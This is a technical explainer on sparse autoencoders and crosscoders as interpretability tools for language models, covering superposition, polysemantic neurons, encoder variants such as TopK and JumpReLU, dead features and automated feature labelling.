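# Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders as tools for studying how neural networks learn representations

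## What does a network learn when it learns representations, and why are single neurons hard to read?

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are methods for studying what a neural network has learned. Both express the network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of those directions track something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns or text in French. A sparse autoencoder does this for one network at one point. A crosscoder does it jointly for several versions of a network, such as copies saved during training, so that researchers can follow a single direction as it forms, changes or disappears. Most of this work is on language models, and it grew out of the finding that their individual units, called neurons, rarely have one meaning each.

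### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Inside the MLP block, a matrix of weights expands the list into a wider hidden layer, a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the residual stream. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

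An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at one layer for one token. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation, usually one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the token that actually came next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. The weights contain no list of concepts, so whatever the network has learned about plural nouns or program code must show in the activations it computes. Researchers call these activations the network's representations.

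Studying how representations form during training requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved along the way, and few developers publish many of them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released sixteen models for such studies, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, 2.1 million per step, and all models trained on the same version of the Pile received the data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The one-billion-parameter version has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. These models are small by present standards, but anyone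 can look up what text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

### What the usual measurements of training leave out

The simplest way to follow training is to plot the loss, which falls smoothly for most of a run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that this smooth curve can hide sudden gains, because the loss averages over every kind of prediction and a gain on one small group of sentences barely changes it. The paper's method, POLCA, splits the change in loss along separate directions in the space of weights that training moved through, then groups the samples whose loss changed in the same way. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, it found groups with their own interpretable breakthroughs.

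*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives an example from BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. In a variant trained to suppress a syntax-related attention pattern, the ability to use context improved in separate jumps, starting with the longest contexts, while the loss on held-out text fell gradually. In ordinary BERT the jumps looked simultaneous, but this may be an artefact, because the saved checkpoints were further apart at that stage of training.

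Benchmarks isolate one ability at a time. BLiMP, a test of English grammar, consists of sentence pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and a model passes an item when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) ran the subject–verb agreement items on checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Accuracy rose from about 50%, or chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through training. Without the extra early checkpoints, the first one after the start of training would be at 2.1 billion tokens, when much of the rise was already over. The model seems to learn agreement with irregular plural subjects first, at around 1 billion tokens, and agreement across a distracting clause later. These scores show when the ability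 appeared, but not whether the model had formed something like a concept of a plural subject or had only learned which verb forms tend to follow which nouns.

Bayazit and her co-authors also compared the activations directly. They fed the same sentences to each checkpoint and computed the cosine similarity of the middle-layer activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Pythia, the similarity shifted over the same stretch as the accuracy. In OLMo-1B, another open model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing over the remaining 99% or so of the run, up to 3 trillion tokens. The similarity score can't be used to identify what changed. Similarity scores can also mislead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of several common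 metrics on which two networks with identical concepts can score as less similar than two networks that share only some concepts.

Linear probes come closer to measuring concepts. A linear probe is a small classifier, essentially a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, that researchers train to predict a label while keeping the network's weights fixed. If it can predict a word's part of speech, the activation holds that information in an easily readable form. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a copy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. On the linguistic probes, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. On most tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, in which the model itself filled in blanks or scored sentences, it took more than half the run to reach 97% of its best result. On many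 of the reasoning tests, the model showed no stable learning.

A probe can find only concepts that someone has prepared labels for. Its classifier may also memorise the labels instead of relying on structure in the activations, so Liu and colleagues ran the same classifier on random word vectors as a baseline. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks, even untrained, make every "A and B" combination of their inputs linearly readable. Testing for use requires an ablation, in which researchers remove a neuron or some other part of the network, for instance by setting it to zero, and measure how the output changes.

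### Neurons with several meanings

Reading neurons one at a time might avoid the need for labels. A researcher collects the passages on which a neuron is most active and works out what they have in common. There is some reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons. In the residual stream no coordinate is special, because one could mix all the coordinates together and reverse the mixing in the weights that read them without changing what the network computes. The same isn't true in the hidden layer of an MLP block, because the nonlinear function there acts on each coordinate separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a privileged basis. It encourages concepts to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

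Sometimes a feature does align with a single neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) documents neurons in Pythia models that detect text in a particular language, or program code. Shi and colleagues report that ablating a neuron for French text raised the loss by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A neuron can therefore detect French quite well and still matter little to the model's predictions.

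More often, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. A neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are common, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of neuron 0 of layer 1, which responds to unrelated short word sequences in every Pythia model studied there.

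Polysemanticity makes it hard to track what a model learns during training. If the citations-and-Korean neuron becomes more active between two checkpoints, the model may be learning Korean or dialogue, or it may be moving one of the neuron's four meanings to other neurons. The neuron's activity alone is not enough to tell which. Ablating the neuron disturbs all four meanings at once. Even a neuron that appears to have a single meaning should be treated with some suspicion, because Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the top examples for randomly chosen directions looked coherent about as often as those for real neurons.

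### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This explanation depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The literature uses "feature" both for a property of the input and for a unit that some method has learned. Here, "concept" refers to the property and "feature" to the learned unit.

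Elhage and colleagues tested superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input *x* is a list of *n* synthetic concept strengths, each zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses this list into a shorter one of *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, so column *i* of *W* is the direction of concept *i*. The network then rebuilds the input as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *W*ᵀ*h* takes the dot product of *h* with each direction and *b* is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance. With five concepts and two dimensions, the network stores the two most important concepts at right angles and drops the other three when all five are present most of the time. When each concept is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores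 all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than two concepts.

Two opposing terms in the loss account for this. Storing a concept reduces the error on that concept, but overlap between two directions adds error because one concept then registers as a little of the other. In the linear network, once the dimensions are full, the added error always cancels the gain from storing another concept. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one concept is present, because the false reading is below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero.

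Three concepts can be represented in a plane by directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. This example omits the offset *b*.

| Strengths of the three concepts | Stored vector | Dot products with the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
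| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, recovery is exact at any strength. With two present at strength 1, each cancels half of the other, so both read 0.5 instead of 1. With all three equally present, the stored vector is zero, the same as when no concepts are present, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart.

How much this matters depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each of the three appears independently on 1% of tokens, about 1% of the tokens that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears on 30% of tokens, the share is about a third. Representing three concepts in two dimensions therefore works well at 1% but poorly at 30%.

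Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller example, in which two concepts are stored in a single dimension with opposite signs. As the concepts become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout captures at most half the variance of either. A linear probe's failure to recover a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

Far more nearly perpendicular directions fit in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of a set of unit directions. For three directions in two dimensions the limit is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement attains. For 10,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions, the width of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's residual stream, it is about 0.02. Such a limit may not be attainable, but Elhage and colleagues cite the related result that, for a fixed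 small tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Small overlaps still add up when many concepts are present on the same token, so sparsity remains essential. A network also need not store every concept. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model with all concepts equally important, distinguishes a partial regime, in which directions already overlap and the network still drops some concepts, from a full regime, in which it represents them all.

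This does not prove that large language models work the same way. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The most direct evidence from Pythia concerns compound words. Shi and colleagues recount that, for one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from other pairings of its parts, although each neuron also responded to unrelated word sequences. The superposition hypothesis predicts this pattern, but its claim is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, and the study did not try to show that.

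Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, so counting polysemantic neurons doesn't measure superposition. If two concepts are stored at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Random starting weights can also leave several concepts on one neuron when there was room to store each separately. Bricken and colleagues give a third example, with a single neuron that is either on or off and four concepts that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for the first concept, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the average loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

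The assumption that concepts are directions also has known exceptions. Shi and colleagues describe language models in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, and altering the activations within those planes changes the models' answers. Some researchers think such circles could themselves come from several correlated one-directional concepts packed into a layer, but this is unresolved. A safer hypothesis is that many concepts, perhaps not all, are directions. Even under this hypothesis, older statistical tools are unsuitable for finding those directions. Principal component analysis, for example, returns at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real, while a sparse autoencoder can learn many more.

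## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into features?

Sparse autoencoders grew out of an older method called sparse coding, which describes each vector in a dataset as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary. For an activation *x*, the description is

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Every activation uses the same directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ but has its own strengths *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, nearly all of which are zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trace coding with more directions than dimensions to a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed learning the set of directions, called a dictionary, from unlabeled data, and their work became a well-known model of how brains process sensory input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham,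 Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field. They aim to learn a dictionary that contains a close match to each direction the language model uses for a concept.

### From sparse coding to a one-pass encoder

Finding the strengths is the hard part. With 512 numbers in an activation and 4,096 directions in the dictionary, there are 512 equations for 4,096 unknown strengths. Many solutions fit, and the method has to find one with very few nonzero strengths. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a feasible time. Classical methods solve an easier version of the problem or search greedily, and they repeat the work for every data vector.

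Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods, then switched to an encoder that computes all the strengths in a single pass, with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. One reason was scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activations. They also worried that an iterative search might recover concepts that the language model itself cannot extract from the activation. The one-pass encoder closely resembles an MLP block, so it should be about as good at extracting concepts as the model is. This argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues point out that it has yet to be settled empirically.

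Computing feature strengths in a single pass is less accurate than searching for a sparse combination. Suppose a dictionary contains two directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, *d*₁ = (1, 0) and *d*₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and an activation contains only the first, at strength 1. A sparse search would return strengths of 1 and 0. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets 1 and 0.5, so it assigns a strength of 0.5 to the second feature even though that feature is absent.

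The encoder does better if it learns a pattern for detecting each feature that is separate from the feature's direction. The pattern (1, −0.58), for example, has a dot product of 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. Bricken and colleagues found such offsets in their trained autoencoders, where the encoder patterns of features with similar directions tilted away from each other. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another small model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder pattern and its direction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder patterns and the feature directions, which halves the memory needed. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP activations.

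Separate patterns can't remove every overlap once there are more directions than dimensions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) therefore distinguishes the ideal strengths for a dataset from those a standard encoder can produce. Dorrell notes that the encoder also restricts which concepts the dictionary can learn. To close this gap, some researchers have gone back to using sparse-coding algorithms instead of the encoder.

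### The encoder, the decoder and one training step

A standard sparse autoencoder consists of two equations:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The first equation is the encoder. *x* is the activation, a list of *n* numbers, and *f* is the list of *m* feature strengths. Row *i* of the matrix *E* is the pattern that detects feature *i*. The vector *c* is an offset close to a typical activation, so the features only need to represent departures from it. The vector *b* holds one number per feature, which shifts the threshold above which the ReLU gives that feature a nonzero strength. The second equation is the decoder. Column *i* of the matrix *D* is the direction *d*ᵢ, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, *n* is 512 and *m* is 4,096.

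Training minimises a loss with two terms:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers mainly care about L0, the average number of features active on a token, but L0 changes in jumps and so has no useful slope for training to follow. They use the L1 penalty as a smooth substitute. Papers scale the two terms differently (Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the coordinates, and Dorrell writes 2λ), so λ values from different papers aren't directly comparable.

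To collect training data for the autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer language model on 40 million passages from the Pile, took the activations of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Training uses no labels and leaves the language model's weights fixed. It runs for a million steps, each using 8,192 activations.

We can work through a whole step with the two-direction example. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), λ is 0.2, and *c* stays at zero, while *b* starts at zero and the rows of *E* start equal to the two directions.

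1. The encoder gives the strengths 1 and 0.5.
2. The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) and 0.5 × (0.5, 0.87) to get the reconstruction (1.25, 0.43).
3. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, so the loss is 0.55.
4. The slope of the loss with respect to strength *i* is 2(*x̂* − *x*)·*d*ᵢ + λ, which comes to 0.7 for the first feature and 1.2 for the second. Both strengths are too high, the second more so.
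5. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the second encoder row from (0.5, 0.87) to (0.38, 0.87), away from the first direction, and lowers its entry in *b* to −0.12. The first row becomes (0.93, 0), with an entry of −0.07. The first direction turns slightly, to about (1, −0.09), and both directions keep their length of 1.

For the same activation, the strengths are now 0.86 and 0.26, and the loss has fallen to about 0.25. In real training, each step averages the slopes over the whole batch and uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

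### Why the penalty shrinks feature strengths

The directions must keep a fixed length because the penalty depends only on the strengths. Without that constraint, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features, and repeating it would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

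Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every column of *D* at length 1. They also remove the part of each gradient that would lengthen a direction before applying the update. The alternative is to leave the lengths free and multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, giving λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + … + *f*ₘ‖*d*ₘ‖). Halving a strength and doubling the length of its direction then leaves the penalty unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) credits this method to Conerly and colleagues. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same best solutions up to scaling, although the second makes training easier. Free lengths are also useful in crosscoders, where a direction can be long at one checkpoint and short at another.

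Neither version stops the penalty from distorting the strengths. Take the smallest possible case, an activation that is a single number *x* and a dictionary with one direction of length 1. If the autoencoder assigns the strength *a*, the loss is

(*x* − *a*)² + λ*a*

Its slope with respect to *a* is −2(*x* − *a*) + λ, and setting this to zero gives *a* = *x* − λ/2. For *x* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9. Setting *a* = 1 would reconstruct *x* perfectly, but lowering *a* to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the squared error and takes 0.02 off the penalty. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Strong and weak features lose the same amount, λ/2, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. At λ = 0.2, a feature with a true strength of 0.3 loses a third of it, and one with a true strength of 0.1 or below drops to zero.

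Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by computing the rescaling factor that minimised the reconstruction error. On a one-layer language model, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were too small, and the shrinkage increased as λ rose.

The same team tested whether it is enough to correct feature strengths after training. They froze the encoder patterns and directions of a trained autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for each feature. This eliminated shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little, and the corrected autoencoder still reconstructed activations much less accurately than one trained with a different encoder from the start. The L1 penalty therefore seems to harm reconstruction mainly by leading training to worse patterns and directions.

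### Encoders that avoid shrinkage

The ReLU encoder uses one number to determine both whether a feature is active and how strong it is. The gated encoder computes them separately, using two paths for each feature. One path produces a gate, which is 1 if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is above zero and 0 otherwise. The other produces a magnitude, and the feature's strength is the gate times the magnitude. Both paths use the same detecting pattern, each with its own scale and offset, so the design adds only two parameters per feature.

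The L1 penalty applies to the gate's weighted sum, not to the feature's magnitude. Since an on/off gate has no usable slope, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a third loss term, which penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from the positive values of the gate's sums through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step then takes about 50% more compute. In their tests, the reconstructions no longer came out too small. Raters who didn't know which autoencoder a feature came from found gated features at least comparable to standard ones, but the difference was too small to show they were better. The researcher still controls sparsity indirectly, by trying different values of λ.

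TopK encoders have no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets L0 by choosing *k*. The loss is just the squared error. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then optimised the strengths of those features. The strengths rose on average with the ReLU autoencoder, as expected if the penalty had held them down, but showed no such tendency with TopK.

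TopK is inflexible because it assigns every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues consider this probably suboptimal. They also found that a TopK autoencoder overfits to its *k*, so reconstruction gets substantially worse if one allows many more active features after training. Adding a second reconstruction loss at 4*k* during training largely fixes this.

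*BatchTopK* limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token. As *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, the encoder pools the values of all *m* features on all *B* tokens in a batch, keeps the *kB* largest and sets the others to zero. The average is still *k* active features per token, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. During training, whether a feature stays active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces the ranking, so each token can be encoded by itself. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced the method and reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. It argues that the features are interpretable because the method is similar to TopK, but does not test this directly.

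*JumpReLU* gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active features, so a strong feature adds no more to the penalty than a weak one, and the penalty does not push strong features to shrink. θ is hard to train because a tiny change in it leaves the loss on almost any single token unchanged, so the slope is zero.

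Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by looking at the average over many tokens. Raising a threshold slightly removes the feature from tokens whose values sit just above it. Each removal saves λ and usually increases the squared error. The slope of the average loss is

(*G* − λ)*p*

where *p* is the density of the feature's values at the threshold and *G* measures how much the squared error rises when the feature drops out there. Gradient descent raises the threshold when *G* is below λ and lowers it when *G* is above, so it settles where a feature at its threshold is just worth its cost. To estimate the slope from a batch, the method uses the tokens whose values fall within a narrow window around θ. Its width is 0.001 in their experiments, on activations scaled to a mean square of 1. A window that is too narrow gives noisy estimates, and one that is too wide gives biased ones.

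The table uses the two-direction example to show how these rules differ. The encoder patterns are set to the two directions rather than learned, and the three activations form one batch. Each cell gives the strengths that the encoder assigns to the two features.

| Encoder | True strengths 1, 0 | True strengths 0.5, 0 | True strengths 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offset 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |
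| ReLU, offset −0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 1 on average | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A ReLU encoder can remove the false reading of 0.5 in the first column only by lowering the offset, which also halves the true strength. The other encoders remove it and leave the true strength at 1. TopK handles the weak feature in the second column correctly but has to drop one of the two features in the third (they tie, so the choice is arbitrary). BatchTopK keeps the three largest of the six values, which amounts to a shared threshold between 0.5 and 1. Like JumpReLU, it keeps both features in the third column but misses the weak one in the second. The strengths of 1.5 come from the overlap between the directions, and a trained encoder could reduce them by tilting its patterns.

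A gated encoder whose two paths share their patterns is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold that depends on the scales and offsets. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than gated autoencoders at any given sparsity, and reconstructions at least as good as TopK's. However, JumpReLU and TopK produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and these features tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Shi and colleagues caution that the ranking of gated against TopK autoencoders depends on how each study matched dictionary sizes and measured quality.

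### Dead features

Some features in a large dictionary may stop activating during training and never recover. A feature with a strength of zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so slightly changing its direction or its encoder pattern doesn't affect the loss, and both get a gradient of zero. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when no countermeasures were used. They also cite a dictionary by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

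Bricken and colleagues revive dead features by resampling. At four points in training, they look for features that have not activated in the last 12,500 steps. For each one, they pick an activation that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, scale it to length 1, and use it as the feature's new direction. The encoder pattern points the same way but has only 0.2 times the average length for live features, so that the feature starts out weak and disturbs the others as little as possible. This worked better than random restarts or not resampling at all. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

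Gao and colleagues instead use an auxiliary loss that acts throughout training. The live features' reconstruction *x̂* leaves an error *e* = *x* − *x̂*. The method builds a reconstruction *ê* of that error from the dead features with the largest encoder values, usually a few hundred of them, and adds a multiple of ‖*e* − *ê*‖² to the loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which adapts the method to a related kind of dictionary, explains that the extra term brings dead features back into use by giving them a gradient again. They learn to reconstruct what the live features miss. Gao and colleagues also start training with each feature's encoder pattern equal to its direction. With both measures, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead.

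Dead features remain a problem in very sparse autoencoders. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on a weather-forecasting network and reported that the sparser ones took much longer to recover their dead features, and that some never recovered all of them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found that dead features increased in BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 15, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these features did activate occasionally, but at intervals longer than the window the benchmark used to classify a feature as dead.

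Comparisons of dead-feature counts depend on the window used. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues use a window of 12,500 steps, or about 100 million tokens. A feature that is alive by either standard can still be worthless. Bricken and colleagues describe a cluster of features that activate on roughly one token in 10 million, almost none of which they could interpret. In his replication, Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of his dictionary belonged to a similar cluster, and nearly all of those features had the same encoder pattern.

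### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature a direction and strengths, but researchers still have to work out what the feature represents. They usually do this as they would for a neuron, by looking at the passages where it is most active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method MaxAct. Doing it by hand for thousands of features is too slow, so researchers use a language model, following a procedure that Bills and colleagues developed for neurons in 2023. The model reads passages marked with the feature's strengths and writes a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some new passages, it predicts how active the feature is on each token. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, which is 1 if their patterns match perfectly and around 0 if the explanation has no predictive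 value.

The choice of passages affects what the score measures. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer, Anthropic's Claude 2, 49 examples per feature. Ten came from the feature's strongest activations, 24 from twelve ranges of weaker activation and five from random text, and ten showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature in other contexts. They then scored the explanation by having the model use it to predict activation strengths, from 0 to 9, on 60 separate examples with a similar mix. Strong activations are far more common in such a test than in ordinary text, so the researchers also computed a score that weighted each example by how often its kind occurs in ordinary text.

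Labels often sound more convincing than their scores justify. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one dictionary, in arbitrary order, with labels by GPT-4. The label for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means predictions from that label were slightly worse than having no relation to the feature's activity. A low score can mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer missed it. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

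A high score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts activity on every "stop" still scores well. It has high recall (it covers most of the places where the feature is active) but low precision (it also covers many places where the feature is inactive). Random test passages rarely contain "stop", so they seldom expose the mistake. The out-of-context examples of Bricken and colleagues are better suited to catching it. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

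Checking precision with a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues tried explanations that need less: sets of short token patterns with wildcards. For each passage that activates a feature, the method finds the shortest ending that still activates it, then tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced. On GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, these patterns had more than 1.5 times as much recall for TopK features as for ReLU features, with slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK features have fewer spurious activations, though the patterns can only capture very simple concepts.

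All of these labels describe the text that activates a feature. Shu and colleagues also describe methods that label a feature from the model's output, for instance by taking the dot product of the feature's direction with the vector that the language model uses to predict each word. One feature in their survey is active on a passage about cooking starch, and its direction most favours words such as "food", "Foods" and "product". The two approaches agree on this feature, but they can differ. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes, and ablating it lowered the prediction of the letter "s" more than any other. An input-based label for this feature would be "apostrophes", while an output-based one would be closer to "an s comes next". Shu and colleagues cite studies in which output-based labels were more useful for controlling what a model writes.

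## Are dictionary features a better unit of analysis than neurons?

The case for dictionary features combines three easily confused claims. They are that people can label features more easily than neurons, that explaining a given behaviour takes fewer features than neurons, and, most ambitiously, that features are what the network actually computes with. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a dictionary could give a readable description of an activation but miss part of what later layers use, and a neuron could be important to the computation even if nobody can put its meaning into words.

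The answer also depends on what counts as a neuron. Suppose one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP block is active on plural subjects, and the block's second matrix adds it to the residual stream along the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The concept takes up one coordinate in the hidden layer but four in the block's output, where each coordinate also carries contributions from other hidden neurons. Only the hidden layer has a privileged basis, so we would expect to find readable neurons there. Several well-known comparisons used coordinates outside the hidden layer, which made neurons look worse than they are.

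### Which units are easier to label

Bricken and colleagues compared the hidden layer's 512 neurons with the 4,096 features of their main dictionary. Team member Adam Jermyn scored a sample of both without knowing which was which. A polysemantic neuron can look coherent to someone who sees only its strongest examples, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. An explanation scored well if it was specific, if Jermyn was confident in it, and if it fit both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval got 12 points, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron interval got 0, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

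Ratings from one person who helped develop the method are weak evidence, but automated tests gave the same result. Claude's explanations predicted activations better for features than for neurons. Claude also had to judge, from the explanation alone, whether a unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is more independent of the training method, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output. The results leave out 460 of the 4,096 features, about 11%, which never or almost never activated. There are also eight times as many features as neurons, so labelling the whole layer takes more labels, even if each one is easier to write.

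Cunningham and colleagues compared more methods, using automated scores on the residual stream of a small Pythia model. They scored 150 directions each from a sparse autoencoder, the ordinary coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher than the alternatives in the last layer. The decline may partly reflect the labelling method, which used only the input text, because features near the output are often best explained by what they make the model predict.

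This comparison is a weak test of neurons, however. Cunningham and colleagues found that the residual stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, which is expected because none of those coordinates is special. Their results for MLP neurons were mixed. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but so many others were dead that there were sometimes fewer live features than neurons. They also found that dictionaries with fewer features than the activation has dimensions scored well. Features therefore seem to be interpretable because of the directions that training picks out, which doesn't require a large dictionary.

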